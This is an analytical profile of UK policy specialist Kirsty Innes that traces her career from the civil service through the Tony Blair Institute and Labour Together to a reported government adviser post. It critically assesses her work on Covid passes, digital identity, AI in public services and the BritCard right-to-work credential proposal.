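# Kirsty Innes: technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute, Labour Together and the UK government

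## Career and posts: from the civil service to technology policy

Kirsty Innes is a British policy specialist who works on how governments use technology, particularly digital identity. She began as a civil servant, joined the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change in 2019 and moved to the think tank Labour Together in October 2023. She became a special adviser at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in September 2025, according to Guido Fawkes, a political news site critical of digital identity schemes.

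Innes's career matters to UK technology policy because digital identity runs through most of it. In June 2025, *BritCard* (Innes, Wild and Boxall, 2025) proposed a mandatory national digital identity. Three months later the government announced its own national scheme. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Digital ID* (2025), every citizen and legal resident would be able to get a free ID on a smartphone, with rollout expected by the end of the parliament. Innes had by then argued for digital identity at two outside organisations, and if the report of her appointment is right, she joined the ministry responsible for digital government in the same month as the announcement. The timing alone doesn't show that she caused the announcement, since many other people had wanted the policy for years.

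### The organisations and the terms

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) is the former prime minister's not-for-profit organisation. The Asian Development Bank's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* describes it as advising political leaders around the world on strategy, policy and delivery, with technology a part of all three. TBI also publishes policy papers under its own name, and most of Innes's traceable work from the period appeared in them.

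Labour Together is a think tank close to the Labour Party. It says that a group of MPs founded it during Labour's "wilderness years" to make the party electable again, and that it now produces ideas for a Labour government. The Electoral Commission, which oversees party finance, regulates it and lists the political donations it receives.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the ministry responsible for AI and digital government. The government set it up in 2023, and Andy Burnham abolished it in his first week as prime minister in July 2026 (RUSI, *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*). Its work went to other departments, including a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (named in The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy*, 2026).

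A special adviser is a political appointee whom a minister brings in for support. The role has existed since 1964. Special advisers are temporary civil servants, but the civil service rule of impartiality does not bind them. The Institute for Government's *Special advisers* explains that they give party political advice that would be improper coming from a permanent official. The distinction matters for Innes because a Treasury official, unlike a special adviser, has to serve whichever party is in office.

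Digital identity is a way for people to prove electronically who they are, or that something about them is true. The Tony Blair Institute's *Time for Digital ID* also includes using that proof to access services securely. Speaking to the technology site ITPro for *Does Britain need a digital ID?*, Innes gave the examples of proving that one can drive in order to rent a car, and proving that one has the right to rent a home.

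A verifiable credential is a narrower concept than digital identity and one way of building it. It is a digitally signed statement, held on a phone for example, that another party can check for authenticity. A public authority could sign the statement "this person may work in the UK" with a secret cryptographic key and send it to the person's phone. An employer's app would then test the signature against a matching key that the authority has made public. The test fails if anyone has altered the statement since the authority signed it. A well-designed credential can also confirm a single fact without revealing the holder's other details.

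BritCard was to be a credential of this type, which employers and landlords would check with a free app. Part of the attraction is that ordinary documents are easy to forge. Beacon and Innes (2021) had already said this about vaccination cards and text messages showing a test result, in *The UK Government Should Take the Lead on Implementing Digital Health Passports*.

### The civil service years

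Innes began her career in central government. The author note in *BritCard* lists the Treasury (the finance ministry), the Foreign Office and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. It describes her work there only as "a range of economic and foreign policy issues".

More specific details come from a biography that Innes, or someone on her behalf, supplied to an identity industry conference in 2021. It appears in the organisers' list of speakers, Eventzilla's *Shiv Aggarwal*, which is titled after another participant. According to the biography, she led on competition policy at the Treasury and headed the Economic and Social Team at the British embassy in Paris. *The brains behind UK Labour’s tech policy* (2023), from the startup news site Sifted, gives the same two posts in the same order and adds that the Paris posting lasted four years.

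Sifted also calls Innes a former "senior civil servant" in the Treasury. This may or may not mean membership of the Senior Civil Service, a formal set of Whitehall grades starting at deputy director, because journalists often use the phrase for anyone with a responsible job. Leading on competition policy would fit either reading. The author note presumably mentions the Foreign Office because of the embassy job, since that department runs Britain's embassies, but no biography identifies a specific post at the Cabinet Office.

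None of these biographies gives a university, a degree or exact dates for any civil service post.

Neither of the two posts named in the biographies was a technology job. On this evidence, Innes came to technology policy as an economic policy generalist, although competition policy touches on technology companies and economic reporting from Paris might too. That background isn't unusual in the think tanks she joined. Virginia Sentance, who directed industrial strategy and clean energy at Labour Together, had worked in the same three departments, according to Labour Together's *Meet the team*.

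### Dates and job titles since 2019

Innes joined TBI in 2019, according to her author note in *BritCard* and the Labour Together staff page. The two use the same wording, so they count as one source. Guido Fawkes separately reported that she spent four years at the institute, ending in October 2023, which is consistent with that date.

Sifted reported on 18 October 2023 that Innes had moved to Labour Together that month, and Labour Together also announced an October start.

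Innes's earliest firmly dated title at TBI is "Director, Digital Government Unit", which TBI's website used when it published the article on health passports on 14 February 2021. Her title between 2019 and then is unclear. The BMJ used the same title that November when it printed *Are vaccine passports and covid passes a valid alternative to lockdown?*, a debate in which Sleat, Innes and Parker (2021) took opposing sides. ITPro was still using it in an article that followed a February 2023 report by Blair and William Hague. UnHerd (2021) introduced her in a video debate as "Head of Digital Government", which looks like a journalist's paraphrase of the same job.

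Later in 2023, the notes to a podcast on Podbean give Innes a different title, TBI's "Director of Public Services Policy". The notes are undated, but the episode was about *The Great Enabler*, a new TBI paper on digital identity that she had co-written. On 22 June 2023, Horton (2023), in *Digital identity key to transformation in public services*, reported on what is evidently the same paper and called it recent, so the new title was in use by about the middle of the year. It is unclear whether the title changed through a promotion or a reorganisation, or whether ITPro had used an out-of-date description.

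Her title varies less at Labour Together. The staff page heads her entry "Director of Technology", but the text beneath has her joining "in October" as "Director of Technology Policy". Somebody probably updated the page after the 2024 election and left Innes's 2023 announcement in the future tense, since the same page lists Jonathan Ashworth as chief executive and mentions that he lost his seat in Parliament in 2024. Labour Digital's *Tech-driven economic growth*, the listing for a panel at a Labour conference after the party had taken office, still uses the longer title. *BritCard*, in June 2025, uses "Director of Technology" again. These seem to be two names for one job.

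| Date | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | Treasury, leading on competition policy | Eventzilla |
| Before 2019, for four years | British embassy in Paris, head of the Economic and Social Team | Eventzilla; Sifted for the length |
| Before 2019 | Cabinet Office, post unknown | Innes and colleagues |
| 2019 | Joins TBI, first title unknown | Innes and colleagues |
| February 2021 to early 2023 | TBI, Director of the Digital Government Unit | Beacon and Innes; ITPro |
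| Around June 2023 | TBI, Director of Public Services Policy | Podbean |
| From October 2023 | Labour Together, Director of Technology Policy, also Director of Technology | Sifted; Labour Together |
| September 2025, as reported | DSIT, special adviser | Guido Fawkes |

The date in the last row is inferred, but the evidence for it is fairly strong. Guido Fawkes wrote that the "new" science secretary, Liz Kendall, had hired Innes "this month". Kendall took office on 5 September 2025, according to her government biography, *The Rt Hon Liz Kendall MP*. The Guido Fawkes report also describes ministers still dodging questions about whether a digital ID scheme was coming, and the government announced the scheme before the end of September.

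There is no good reason to think that TBI ever called Innes its "director of technology policy". None of the descriptions of her from the TBI years, whether by the institute, the BMJ or the press, uses the phrase, which first appears with her move to Labour Together. TBI did have similar titles, but other people held them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Jakob Mökander*, for instance, describes Mökander, a researcher on AI governance, as TBI's Director of Science & Technology Policy. Anyone who says Innes held the technology policy directorship at TBI has probably confused her two employers. Guido Fawkes correctly attached the title "Tech Policy Director" to Labour Together.

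Innes's new job at Labour Together had a wider brief than digital identity. From the start, she worked on technology inclusion, regional productivity, competitiveness, lifelong skills and AI. Sifted asked Labour politicians and think tank staff who was shaping the party's technology policy, and placed Innes in a "second orbit" around the shadow ministers and their advisers.

### Innes's unit and TBI's technology team

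Innes very probably belonged to TBI's Technology and Public Policy team, though none of her own biographies names it. The evidence is circumstantial. Rosie Beacon, her co-author on the health passports article, was a member, according to the World Bank's *Rosie Beacon*, and TBI filed the article under "Technology Policy". The team's listed topics also included digital identity, the subject Innes kept returning to.

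Two people are known to have led the team while Innes was at the institute. Chris Yiu, a former general manager at Uber who had also held posts at the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, ran it as an executive director, according to the Open Rights Group's *Chris Yiu*. That profile is undated, but its photograph is stored in a folder for February 2021, which suggests that Yiu led the team around the time the health passports article came out. By June 2022 the executive director was Sam Sharps. Sharps (2022), in *Governments May Have Fallen Out of Love With Tech*, put the team at more than 40 policy and subject experts, covering cryptocurrency, cybersecurity, climate adaptation and technology startups as well as digital identity. If Innes's unit did sit inside the team, she would have worked under Yiu and later Sharps. The 2023 change of title makes this less certain, because a director of public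 services policy could as easily have sat outside the team.

The Digital Government Unit's purpose, according to the conference biography, was to show policymakers how to "remake the state for the Internet era" and use technology to improve public services. Its work also extended to the gig economy. The Tony Blair Institute's *Making It Work* (2022), a review of more than 100 reports and articles on the subject, was the first part of the unit's project on how people in four countries experience working through digital platforms. The paper has no named authors, and the evidence connecting Innes with the project is Sifted's remark that she took part in research on the gig economy at the institute.

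Sharps's essay gives some idea of the thinking around her. Sharps argued that governments were putting their energy into fights with a few very large technology companies, which are mostly about money and market power and do little to change how anyone uses technology. Sharps wanted them to save some of that effort for using technology to carry out policy and reorganise the state. On this view, putting existing services online was only a beginning, because the systems underneath would have to change too. The Digital Government Unit worked on these changes, and digital identity was an obvious place to start, since a government that wants to join up its services needs a reliable way of knowing who is using them.

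## Work at the Tony Blair Institute: Covid passes, digital identity and AI

Innes's earliest traceable work at TBI dealt with the pandemic. It raised a general problem in digital identity, which is how people can prove one fact about themselves without disclosing others. By 2023 she was applying similar technology to benefits, school records and immigration checks. Her published work covers AI only later, mainly in a report where her own contribution is hard to identify.

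### The case for a Covid pass

In February 2021 the UK was in lockdown and most adults were still waiting for a first vaccine dose. Beacon and Innes argued that people should be able to travel, visit care homes and attend large events if they could use proof of vaccination or a recent negative test to show that they were unlikely to spread the virus. Accepting tests was central to their argument, because a pass only for vaccinated people would have created what they called a "two-tier system" that excluded people still waiting for a vaccine.

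They admitted that giving people different rights according to their health is no way to run a society in normal times. But they argued that the government was already doing it, since anyone who tested positive had to isolate and everyone else was in lockdown, and that a pass would at least let some people out. This is a decent argument, but only during a lockdown. Once the general restrictions have gone, a compulsory pass takes away a freedom that people without one would otherwise have. TBI was proposing such a pass by that summer.

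The technology they had in mind was fairly simple to use. A venue would scan a code and see a green tick or a red cross. One product they described, from the companies Mvine and iProov, recognised the holder's face without giving the venue even a name. Visitors without a smartphone could have their picture taken on the venue's device. The evidence that screening worked was limited to a mass testing pilot in Slovakia and a music festival in Spain that reported no infections.

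*Less Risk, More Freedom*, a Tony Blair Institute paper from June 2021, was less consistent about tests. In some passages, a recent negative test counts the same as vaccination. In others, venues may choose to admit only the vaccinated, and testing is "the exception, and not the rule", for people who can't have the vaccine for medical reasons. It isn't clear who wrote the paper, so it shows the institute's position but not necessarily Innes's. By November Innes was again arguing for passes that accepted tests.

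In a BMJ debate, Innes and Daniel Sleat, who headed a research unit at TBI, argued that passes were a valid alternative to lockdown. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, argued against them. Innes and Sleat began by distinguishing vaccine passports from Covid passes, which people often confused. A vaccine passport shows only whether the holder has been vaccinated, while a Covid pass can also show a recent negative test or an antibody test indicating past infection.

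Innes and Sleat argued that each of these makes a person less likely to be carrying the virus. If venues admit only people with one of them, fewer infectious people will be in crowded rooms and the virus will spread more slowly. They also argued that a government has to restrict something when cases surge, and that if it can't tell who is less likely to be infectious, it has to restrict everyone. They concluded that a pass is better than another lockdown, provided that its side effects are tolerable, and they thought careful design and tight legislation could make them so.

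The claim about the alternative to passes is the weakest. Innes and Sleat presented a choice between making everyone stay at home and making "only those with the virus" do so, but no pass can single out infected people. It keeps out people who lack proof, most of whom are healthy, and lets in some who are infected. Governments also had milder options than lockdown, such as masks and distancing.

Innes and Sleat's two main pieces of evidence were a model and a government trial of reopened events. The trial's first phase found 28 cases among the 7,764 people who completed all the required tests, or about one in 280. Innes and Sleat did not compare this rate with the rate at similar events that anyone could enter. TBI itself had called the results inconclusive that July, partly because the events took place before the more contagious Delta variant became dominant.

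### Where the 30 per cent figure came from

Innes and Sleat wrote that mandatory Covid passes could have cut cases and deaths in England by up to 30 per cent after restrictions ended on 19 July 2021. The figure comes from the Tony Blair Institute's *Pass Time* (2021), published two weeks before that date. The proposal was to require the pass at nightclubs, indoor performances, sports matches and other large events while cases were high, and to lift the requirement when they fell. It is unclear whether Innes worked on the modelling.

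The institute built a simplified copy of a model by Imperial College London. The copy was an SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people and calculates how many move from one group to the next each day. The modellers ran it separately for seven regions of England and added up the results. On Imperial's central assumptions, it estimated 19.2 million infections, close to the original's 19.4 million. When reopening raised transmission more sharply, it estimated 24.4 million, well below the original's 30 million.

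The most important input is the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The modellers used a version that ignores immunity, so it reflects how contagious the virus is and how much people mix. Following Imperial, they assumed that full reopening would raise it from 2.8 to 4.2. A pass could help by keeping some infectious people out of crowds, which lowers the number, or by persuading hesitant people to get vaccinated. These effects partly offset each other, because the more people get vaccinated, the more people the pass lets in. The institute therefore modelled two scenarios.

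| | No pass | Larger effect on vaccination | Larger effect on transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed cut in the reproduction number | None | 10% | 15% |
| Assumed cut in vaccine refusal | None | 33% | 25% |
| Infections over a year | 13.8 million | 10.8 million (22% fewer) | 9.4 million (32% fewer) |
| Peak daily infections | 240,000 | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths | 29,000 | 22,400 | 19,600 |

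The model's results depend almost entirely on the assumption, which it does not test, that a pass would lower the reproduction number by 10 or 15 per cent. The estimate for vaccine refusal drew on some polling from Israel, but for transmission the Tony Blair Institute offered only an upper limit, in which a perfect pass would cancel the whole rise from 2.8 to 4.2. Cuts of 10 and 15 per cent would cancel roughly 30 and 45 per cent of that rise. This may be generous, since part of the rise would come from private gatherings, where nobody would check passes.

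The fall in deaths is not a separate finding either, because the modellers calculated deaths by multiplying infections by a fixed fatality rate, which meant deaths had to fall by the same percentage as cases.

The results also varied considerably with the assumptions about Delta. TBI assumed the variant was 42 per cent more transmissible than Alpha, based on recent case growth. With Imperial's own central figure of 65 per cent, the benefit of a pass shrank to 12 per cent in one scenario and 19 per cent in the other. If Delta was much better at evading immunity, the benefit shrank to 9 and 14 per cent. The institute called the effects "robust", but only their direction stayed the same across these assumptions.

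"As much as 30%" was thus a reasonable summary of the better scenario, but it left out a lot of uncertainty. The National's *Tony Blair institute says mandatory Covid passports would cut cases by 40%* (2021) gave a higher figure, but that was for the pass combined with vaccinating everyone over 12.

### Parker's objections

Parker didn't rule out passes as a way of leaving lockdown, but objected that governments were turning to them before anyone had shown how well they worked compared with other measures, or had built the legal protections they would need. Parker's example was Boardmasters, an outdoor festival in Cornwall in August 2021, which used vaccine passports with additional testing and was followed by almost 5,000 cases. This shows that a pass can't make an event safe. As with the 28 cases in the government trial, though, nobody knows how many people would have caught Covid without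 the checks.

Parker worried more about what passes would do to society, and on this point the debate was more evenly matched. One risk was that passes would exclude people who couldn't have the vaccine, had received a brand that the rules might not recognise, or couldn't easily get or afford tests. Innes and Sleat proposed accepting several kinds of proof, which would help people who couldn't have the vaccine but wouldn't make tests cheaper.

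Parker also warned that passes would make it normal for third parties to police people's status. This would fall hardest on minority ethnic people, who already face over-policing, and on people with insecure citizenship, who might fear an identity system. Innes and Sleat proposed a pass that confirms the holder's status without revealing anything else, including the date or type of vaccination. This protects medical details but doesn't help people whose problem is being stopped at the door and asked for their status.

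Another risk was that the technology would outlast the emergency. Parker quoted an expert consulted by the Ada Lovelace Institute: "Once the road has been built, good luck not using it." Innes and Sleat wanted a law confining passes to the Covid pandemic, and, like Parker, they wanted a "sunset" clause, under which the law would lapse unless Parliament renewed it. But Innes and Sleat also hoped for a pass that would work in cinemas, at stadiums and at borders around the world, and a system on that scale would be hard to dismantle even after the law lapsed.

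Covid passes played a brief and small part in the UK's response, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Covid Pass*. France and Italy used them much more widely, but the Institute for Government's *Covid passports* records that both countries announced an end to their schemes in March 2022. This counts against the fear that passes would become permanent. The UK pass did have a lasting effect, though one that few people would object to. It brought 18 million more people to the NHS App, and many of them went on to book doctor's appointments with it.

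The scientific evidence had also changed. *COVID passes*, an article from the vaccine alliance Gavi that repeated TBI's modelling estimate, noted that the Omicron variant seemed better able to infect people with two doses. A vaccination record was therefore less informative to a venue than it had been in the summer. The Tony Blair Institute's *Covid Passes* (2022) acknowledged that the early analysis was done before there was much real-world evidence. After reassessing passes, the institute still considered them useful for managing risk, though "not infallible".

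### Digital identity for public services

A gig economy project by Innes's unit appears to have led to the Tony Blair Institute's *Freedom Jobs*, which reports research with platform workers in London, Jakarta, Nairobi and Singapore. Workers in all four cities judged jobs partly by the control and flexibility they offered. It isn't clear which parts Innes worked on.

In February 2023 Tony Blair and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, called for a single digital identity for all residents, held as a wallet on a personal device, according to techUK's *New joint report from Tony Blair and William Hague*. Innes defended the idea to ITPro, citing an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that a system covering public and private services could be worth 3 per cent of GDP.

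Innes said that people took some comfort from the government's reputation for being "unjoined up and crap", because it seemed too disorganised to combine what it knew about them. She thought this a poor basis for privacy. She also saw no proportionate argument for giving up useful technology because of "a potential risk in the future", though she accepted the need for guardrails and a working democracy. Her argument doesn't quite answer Parker's objection that a system is hardest to remove once the risk has arrived.

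*ITPro* also described the failure of an earlier system, GOV.UK Verify, which relied on outside companies, such as banks and mobile networks, to vouch for people's identities. It struggled with people who had little credit history, many of whom were heavy users of public services. Tom Fisher of the campaign group Privacy International warned that a new system could further exclude people who have trouble getting online. Innes expected the government to take on more of the underlying infrastructure itself, partly to make sure everyone could use it.

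Innes's thinking from this period is set out most fully in *The Great Enabler*, which the Tony Blair Institute published on 15 June 2023. It isn't clear who her co-authors were. The paper starts with how disjointed access to government services was. People had more than 190 ways to set up accounts with local and national services, and 44 ways to sign in. They often couldn't find out what the government knew about them, or control how departments shared that information.

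The paper proposed one digital wallet for each person, holding several verifiable credentials such as a driving licence. People could also use the wallet to see the data that different public bodies held about them and decide who else could have it. There would be no new central database, because it would attract hackers. As with the Covid pass, holders would reveal no more than necessary, so they could prove they were over 18 without giving a date of birth. Unlike *BritCard* two years later, the paper didn't call for a compulsory scheme.

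One of the examples is child benefit. At present a parent has to claim it after the birth. Under the proposal, the hospital would record the birth, the parents would agree to share that record with the benefits office, and the payments would start without a separate form. The office could trust the record because it came from the hospital, and it would already know who the parents were from their digital identities. (The paper has the record going to the Department for Work and Pensions. It is the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, that pays child benefit, so the slip rather supports the authors' point about how confusing the system is.)

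The paper's best evidence for this approach comes from Portugal, where the government automatically gave a discounted energy tariff to households that qualified. The number receiving it rose from 150,000 to 725,000. The Portuguese government did this by linking the records of energy companies, the tax authority and the social security system, whereas under the paper's proposal for Britain, individuals would consent to each disclosure. People who never applied for a discount might not approve a data request either, so the gain from a wallet could be much smaller.

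The immigration proposals are also hard to reconcile with individual control. Employers and landlords would be able to check instantly whether someone had the right to work or rent, which was intended to deter people from crossing the Channel in small boats. Government agencies would also share data so that they could easily identify anyone who had broken immigration rules. Those people would be unlikely to share the information by choice, so this part of the system couldn't depend on consent.

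The government later planned to solve the problem of scattered accounts with a government-issued identity, but ministers dropped the plan in July 2026 and the problem remained. The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026) describes a range of identity services and standards still in use after that decision.

### The 2023 report on AI

In *A New National Purpose*, published two days before *The Great Enabler*, Blair and Hague (2023) called for a much larger British effort on AI. The title page lists Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth as authors. It lists Innes as one of seven contributors, with Pete Furlong, Melanie Garson, Alexander Iosad, Oliver Large, John-Clark Levin and Kevin Zandermann.

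The report recommended giving researchers access to 30,000 of the specialised chips used to train AI, instead of the 3,000 the government planned. It also called for an exascale supercomputer, able to do a billion billion calculations a second, within a year instead of by 2026. A new national laboratory with the working name Sentinel would test advanced AI systems and look for ways to control them. The report argued that a regulator would have to do its own research because nobody yet knew how to check whether such systems were safe. Sentinel would eventually become the "brain" of an international regulator.

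Blair and Hague suggested that the government start by using existing AI tools for drafting and for allocating casework, and appoint a chief AI officer in every department. Later, public bodies would use AI to find people who qualified for a service before they applied. Software would estimate the probability that someone was eligible, instead of testing each case against rigid rules, and pass borderline cases to a person for review. They also proposed an Advanced Procurement Agency, which would buy promising technology from young companies and accept that some of it would fail.

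Some of this happened in a different form. The government's existing AI taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It tests advanced models, much as Sentinel would have done, but was set up without regulatory powers. The exascale machine missed the one-year target, as ministers shelved the project in August 2024 and revived it the following June. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) took up the broader aim of getting more AI into public services and the economy, and the government endorsed its recommendations on publication. In April 2026 ministers launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million investment programme for the British AI industry, which Kendall described in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*. It is unclear whether the 2023 report caused any of this, as many other people were also asking for more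 computing power and faster adoption.

The report covers semiconductors, deepfakes, nuclear weapons and robotics, and does not indicate who contributed what, so its recommendations cannot be assumed to be Innes's own. When TBI launched it, Macon-Cooney sat on the panel for the institute, according to Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain*. Innes's influence is most likely in the passages on public services. One of them, which praises Austria for starting family benefits within days of a birth being registered, resembles *The Great Enabler*.

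The two papers differ on consent. In the AI report, public bodies use the data they already hold to work out who is eligible, while in *The Great Enabler* the family decides whether the hospital may pass the information on.

*The Great Enabler* is a better guide to what Innes thought about AI in 2023, because she co-wrote it. AI is a secondary topic in the paper. Pupils who agreed to share their school records could have an AI learning assistant that adapted lessons to them, and generative AI could tailor other services in the same way. Both uses depend on the identity system to supply reliable data about the person being served.

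## Labour Together and the BritCard proposal

Innes had a broad technology brief at Labour Together, but she published little on AI under her own name in those years. She again developed her work on digital identity the most.

### AI and public services

Innes's main piece on AI, *AI-pocalypse?*, came out in November 2023, as Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. She and her co-author, Middleton, complained that the summit would dwell on existential risks and overlook what AI was already doing to people in Britain. They cited Labour Together polling in which 82 per cent of voters were concerned about AI spreading misinformation, 73 per cent about job losses and 72 per cent about employers using it to monitor or control staff. Existential risk came fourth. The poll shows which risks worry voters, not which are most serious, and a government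 can work on existential risks and present harms at the same time.

In the polling, only 11 per cent of people were more excited than concerned about AI in general, but 69 per cent supported using it to help hospitals predict admissions and manage beds, and 65 per cent supported using it to find benefit fraud. Middleton and Innes concluded that people would accept AI if it improved public services and the government earned their trust with personal data. While 64 per cent trusted the NHS with their data, only 39 per cent trusted central and local government, and 58 per cent worried about departments sharing their data inappropriately without telling them.

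On skills, Middleton and Innes pointed to Ukraine, which had adapted an online digital literacy service to retrain people displaced by the war. They also warned that automation could widen the gaps between British regions. These were topics for future work more than worked-out policies.

Later that month, Dawood quoted Innes on regulation in *Will Labour grasp the opportunities of new technology?* She wanted rules that supported innovation and could keep up with the technology, and she recommended the "sandboxes" used in finance, where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Her position was fairly conventional and left open how strictly to regulate the most advanced models, for which Labour's Peter Kyle had already promised safety testing and reporting requirements.

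In January 2025, Labour Together published a newsletter, *AI can transform the UK*, welcoming the government's AI plan. Jonathan Ashworth signed it, so it isn't evidence of Innes's own views.

### The newsletter on digital identity

Innes signed a later issue of the newsletter, from early 2025. *Why all the fuss about digital ID?* began, like *The Great Enabler*, with the large number of separate government log-ins. Innes thought the biggest benefit might come from combining data across departments to see how services could improve, with better transparency and consent for the people concerned.

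Innes relied on cost estimates from TBI, her former employer, which had long campaigned for the policy. TBI estimated that a national system would cost about £1 billion to set up and £100 million a year to run, and would save taxpayers a net £2 billion a year. On these figures, about six months of full savings would cover the set-up cost, and Innes called the system "something of a bargain". The saving is much harder to predict than the cost, because it depends on less fraud, higher tax receipts and better targeting of economic support.

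Illegal migration appears in the newsletter only briefly, as one of the problems that supporters say digital identity could help to solve. By June, it was the main argument for digital identity in BritCard, which Innes and colleagues published as part of a Labour Together series on migration. They openly argued that the government should start with one or two politically significant uses and build a fuller identity system from there.

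### One hiring, step by step

Innes wrote the BritCard paper with Morgan Wild, the think tank's chief policy adviser, and Laurel Boxall, a technology policy adviser who specialised in public attitudes. Coverage often doesn't name all three. Some articles name only one author, and Biometric Update's *Reimagined UK digital ID, wallet proposed by Labour think-tank* credits Labour Together as a whole. The paper doesn't indicate who wrote which part, so its arguments belong to all three.

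Employers already have to check that new recruits are allowed to work in the UK. Migrants can prove this with an eVisa, an online record of their immigration status, while British and Irish citizens show a passport or one of 15 other documents. Under BritCard, everyone would use the same kind of digital credential.

If a restaurant wanted to hire a waiter with a British passport, the waiter would first open an account with One Login, the government's system for signing in and proving identity online. A new Home Office service would then find the waiter in the passport database, create a right-to-work credential containing a photograph, and send it to the GOV.UK Wallet on the waiter's phone. For a migrant, the service would use the database behind eVisas instead.

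The waiter then unlocks the phone and shows the credential, which the manager scans with a free app. The app verifies the digital signature and can check with a central service whether the government has revoked the credential. The manager compares the photograph with the person holding the phone. The app also shows whether the right to work is permanent or ends with a visa. If the waiter has no current right to work, the manager must not hire them.

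The check leaves a record with the Home Office, which compares the number of checks a business has made with the number of staff on its payroll tax returns. A restaurant that has added 20 people to its payroll but made only five checks is a good candidate for an inspection.

The BritCard paper does not fully work out this last step. Its main argument says that every check creates a record, but its technical specification makes logging optional. The paper also rejects making employers re-check existing staff, yet it suggests comparing the number of checks with the total number of employees. That would make any business with long-serving staff look suspicious, so the Home Office would have to compare checks with new starters instead.

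Innes and her colleagues suggested making BritCard available on 1 September 2027 and compulsory from 1 March 2028, but only for new employment and rental contracts. Since few people change jobs or homes in any one month, the requirement would affect people gradually.

### Why the estimate was lower than TBI's

Labour Together's BritCard paper put the cost of building the system at £140 million to £400 million, with another £5 million to £10 million a year to run it. TBI's estimate of £1 billion was far higher, mainly because it was for a larger project, a national digital identity system. BritCard would be a right-to-work and right-to-rent credential that reused One Login, the GOV.UK Wallet and the Home Office's existing databases.

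| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Upgrading and rebranding the GOV.UK app | £10 million |
| Improving the passport and immigration databases | £10 million |
| Service that issues credentials | £20 million |
| Verifier app and verification service | £30 million |
| Total of the listed items | £70 million |

Adding 50% to allow for optimism brings the total to £105 million, and *BritCard* states that even with some extra for coordination it should not exceed £150 million. That roughly explains the low end of the paper's cost range, but *BritCard* does not explain the high end.

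Reusing existing systems also makes the project look cheaper than it is, because the cost of finishing them falls on other budgets. In *The "BritCard" digital ID proposal is a good idea*, O'Malley supported the plan partly because so much of the technology already existed. But he described One Login as still rolling out slowly, for services such as import licences and Welsh fishing permits. The big tax and benefits services had not yet moved to it.

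The largest gap is probably enrolment. Coleman noted in *'BritCard' digital ID risks shutting millions of people out of everyday life* that TBI's £1 billion was meant to pay for "large scale enrolment", and thought even that figure was optimistic. Innes and colleagues proposed learning from the EU Settlement Scheme, which gave EU citizens a new immigration status after Brexit. It handled 8 million applications at a predicted cost of around £500 million, and the applicants already had biometric identity documents. The 2021 census found about 8 million UK residents without any passport. Some of them are children, and many of the adults have other documents, but finding the remaining adults and verifying their identities could easily cost more than all the software.

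### The February 2025 poll

Labour Together polled 1,912 adults in Great Britain from 26 to 28 February 2025. About 80 per cent supported using a digital ID for right-to-work checks and 79 per cent for right-to-rent checks. Innes and colleagues took this as a sign that BritCard would be "immensely popular".

The poll's wording justifies somewhat less confidence. Pollsters asked how far people would support or oppose "this ID card being introduced" if employers used it to check whether someone had the right to work. The paper doesn't reproduce the description that "this" refers to, so it is unclear whether people knew the card would be compulsory. The question itself doesn't mention that a passport would no longer be enough to get a job, or that the Home Office would keep a record of the check.

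Each question also tied the card to a purpose that most people already favour. Support was around 80 per cent for every use in the poll, including checks on benefit claims, free healthcare and criminal records. Similar support for such different uses suggests that people were mostly approving of the checks, and they may not have had much of an opinion about the card.

When asked about risks, 40 per cent chose misuse by the government "down the line" and 33 per cent chose the cost. If 80 per cent backed the right-to-work use and 40 per cent named misuse, at least 20 per cent did both. Their approval probably depended on safeguards that the question didn't describe.

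The poll is still reasonable evidence that the idea was not deeply unpopular in early 2025. The thousands of mostly hostile submissions that MPs later received don't refute it, because they came from people who chose to take part. But support for a hypothetical card was fragile. According to Computer Weekly, the Home Affairs Committee, which scrutinises the Home Office, later found that the government's announcement had "undermined what existing public support" there was.

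### Better enforcement

Innes and colleagues argued that right-to-work rules were close to optional. They divided the number of companies by the number of enforcement actions in a year and calculated that a typical employer could expect a visit once every 150 years. Inspections aren't random, so a business in a high-risk trade can expect one sooner. They also cited a Home Office survey in which 80 per cent of businesses got at least one question about the rules wrong.

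BritCard would help most where employers are honest. It would make forgery harder, and managers would no longer need to know what 16 different documents look like. The gain would come mainly from detecting people who pose as British or Irish citizens, since migrants can already prove their status through an online system.

A digital ID would do much less about employers who ignore the law. Edgar Whitley, who studies information systems at the London School of Economics, told MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Harnessing the potential of new digital forms of identification* (2025) that it won't persuade a rogue employer to start checking. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, also objected that the scheme would burden those who already obey the law.

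The BritCard paper answered that the payroll comparison would rule out compliant businesses, leaving inspectors more time for the others. It acknowledged that cash-in-hand employers would need "other enhanced enforcement approaches". This answer is sensible but limited, because the comparison finds businesses that put workers on the payroll and skip the checks. It misses businesses that pay in cash and report neither the workers nor the checks, since their records match.

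It is even more doubtful that the scheme would deter anyone from coming to Britain. The BritCard paper acknowledged that most people who arrive in small boats claim asylum, and that Home Office research gives Britain's reputation as a "soft touch" only a limited role in their journeys. Its evidence on behaviour came from Arizona, which made employers verify workers electronically. Some Mexican migrants left the state, but they moved to other American states rather than back to Mexico.

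Better enforcement also may not need a compulsory card. Alexander Iosad of TBI, who supports digital identity, told the Home Affairs Committee that the advantages come from checking someone's status against government data, whatever channel the employer uses. An employer could do that with a passport number. This seems right, and it weakens the case for requiring everyone to hold a new credential, but not the case for offering one.

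### Protection against another Windrush

The other main argument in the BritCard paper was that if the state demands proof of people's right to live in Britain, it should also give them that proof. Some people have the right but can't prove it. In the Windrush scandal, the Home Office treated long-settled residents as illegal immigrants because they lacked papers. Many had come legally from the Caribbean as children. People lost jobs and homes. According to the paper, the government wrongly detained or deported at least 164 British citizens.

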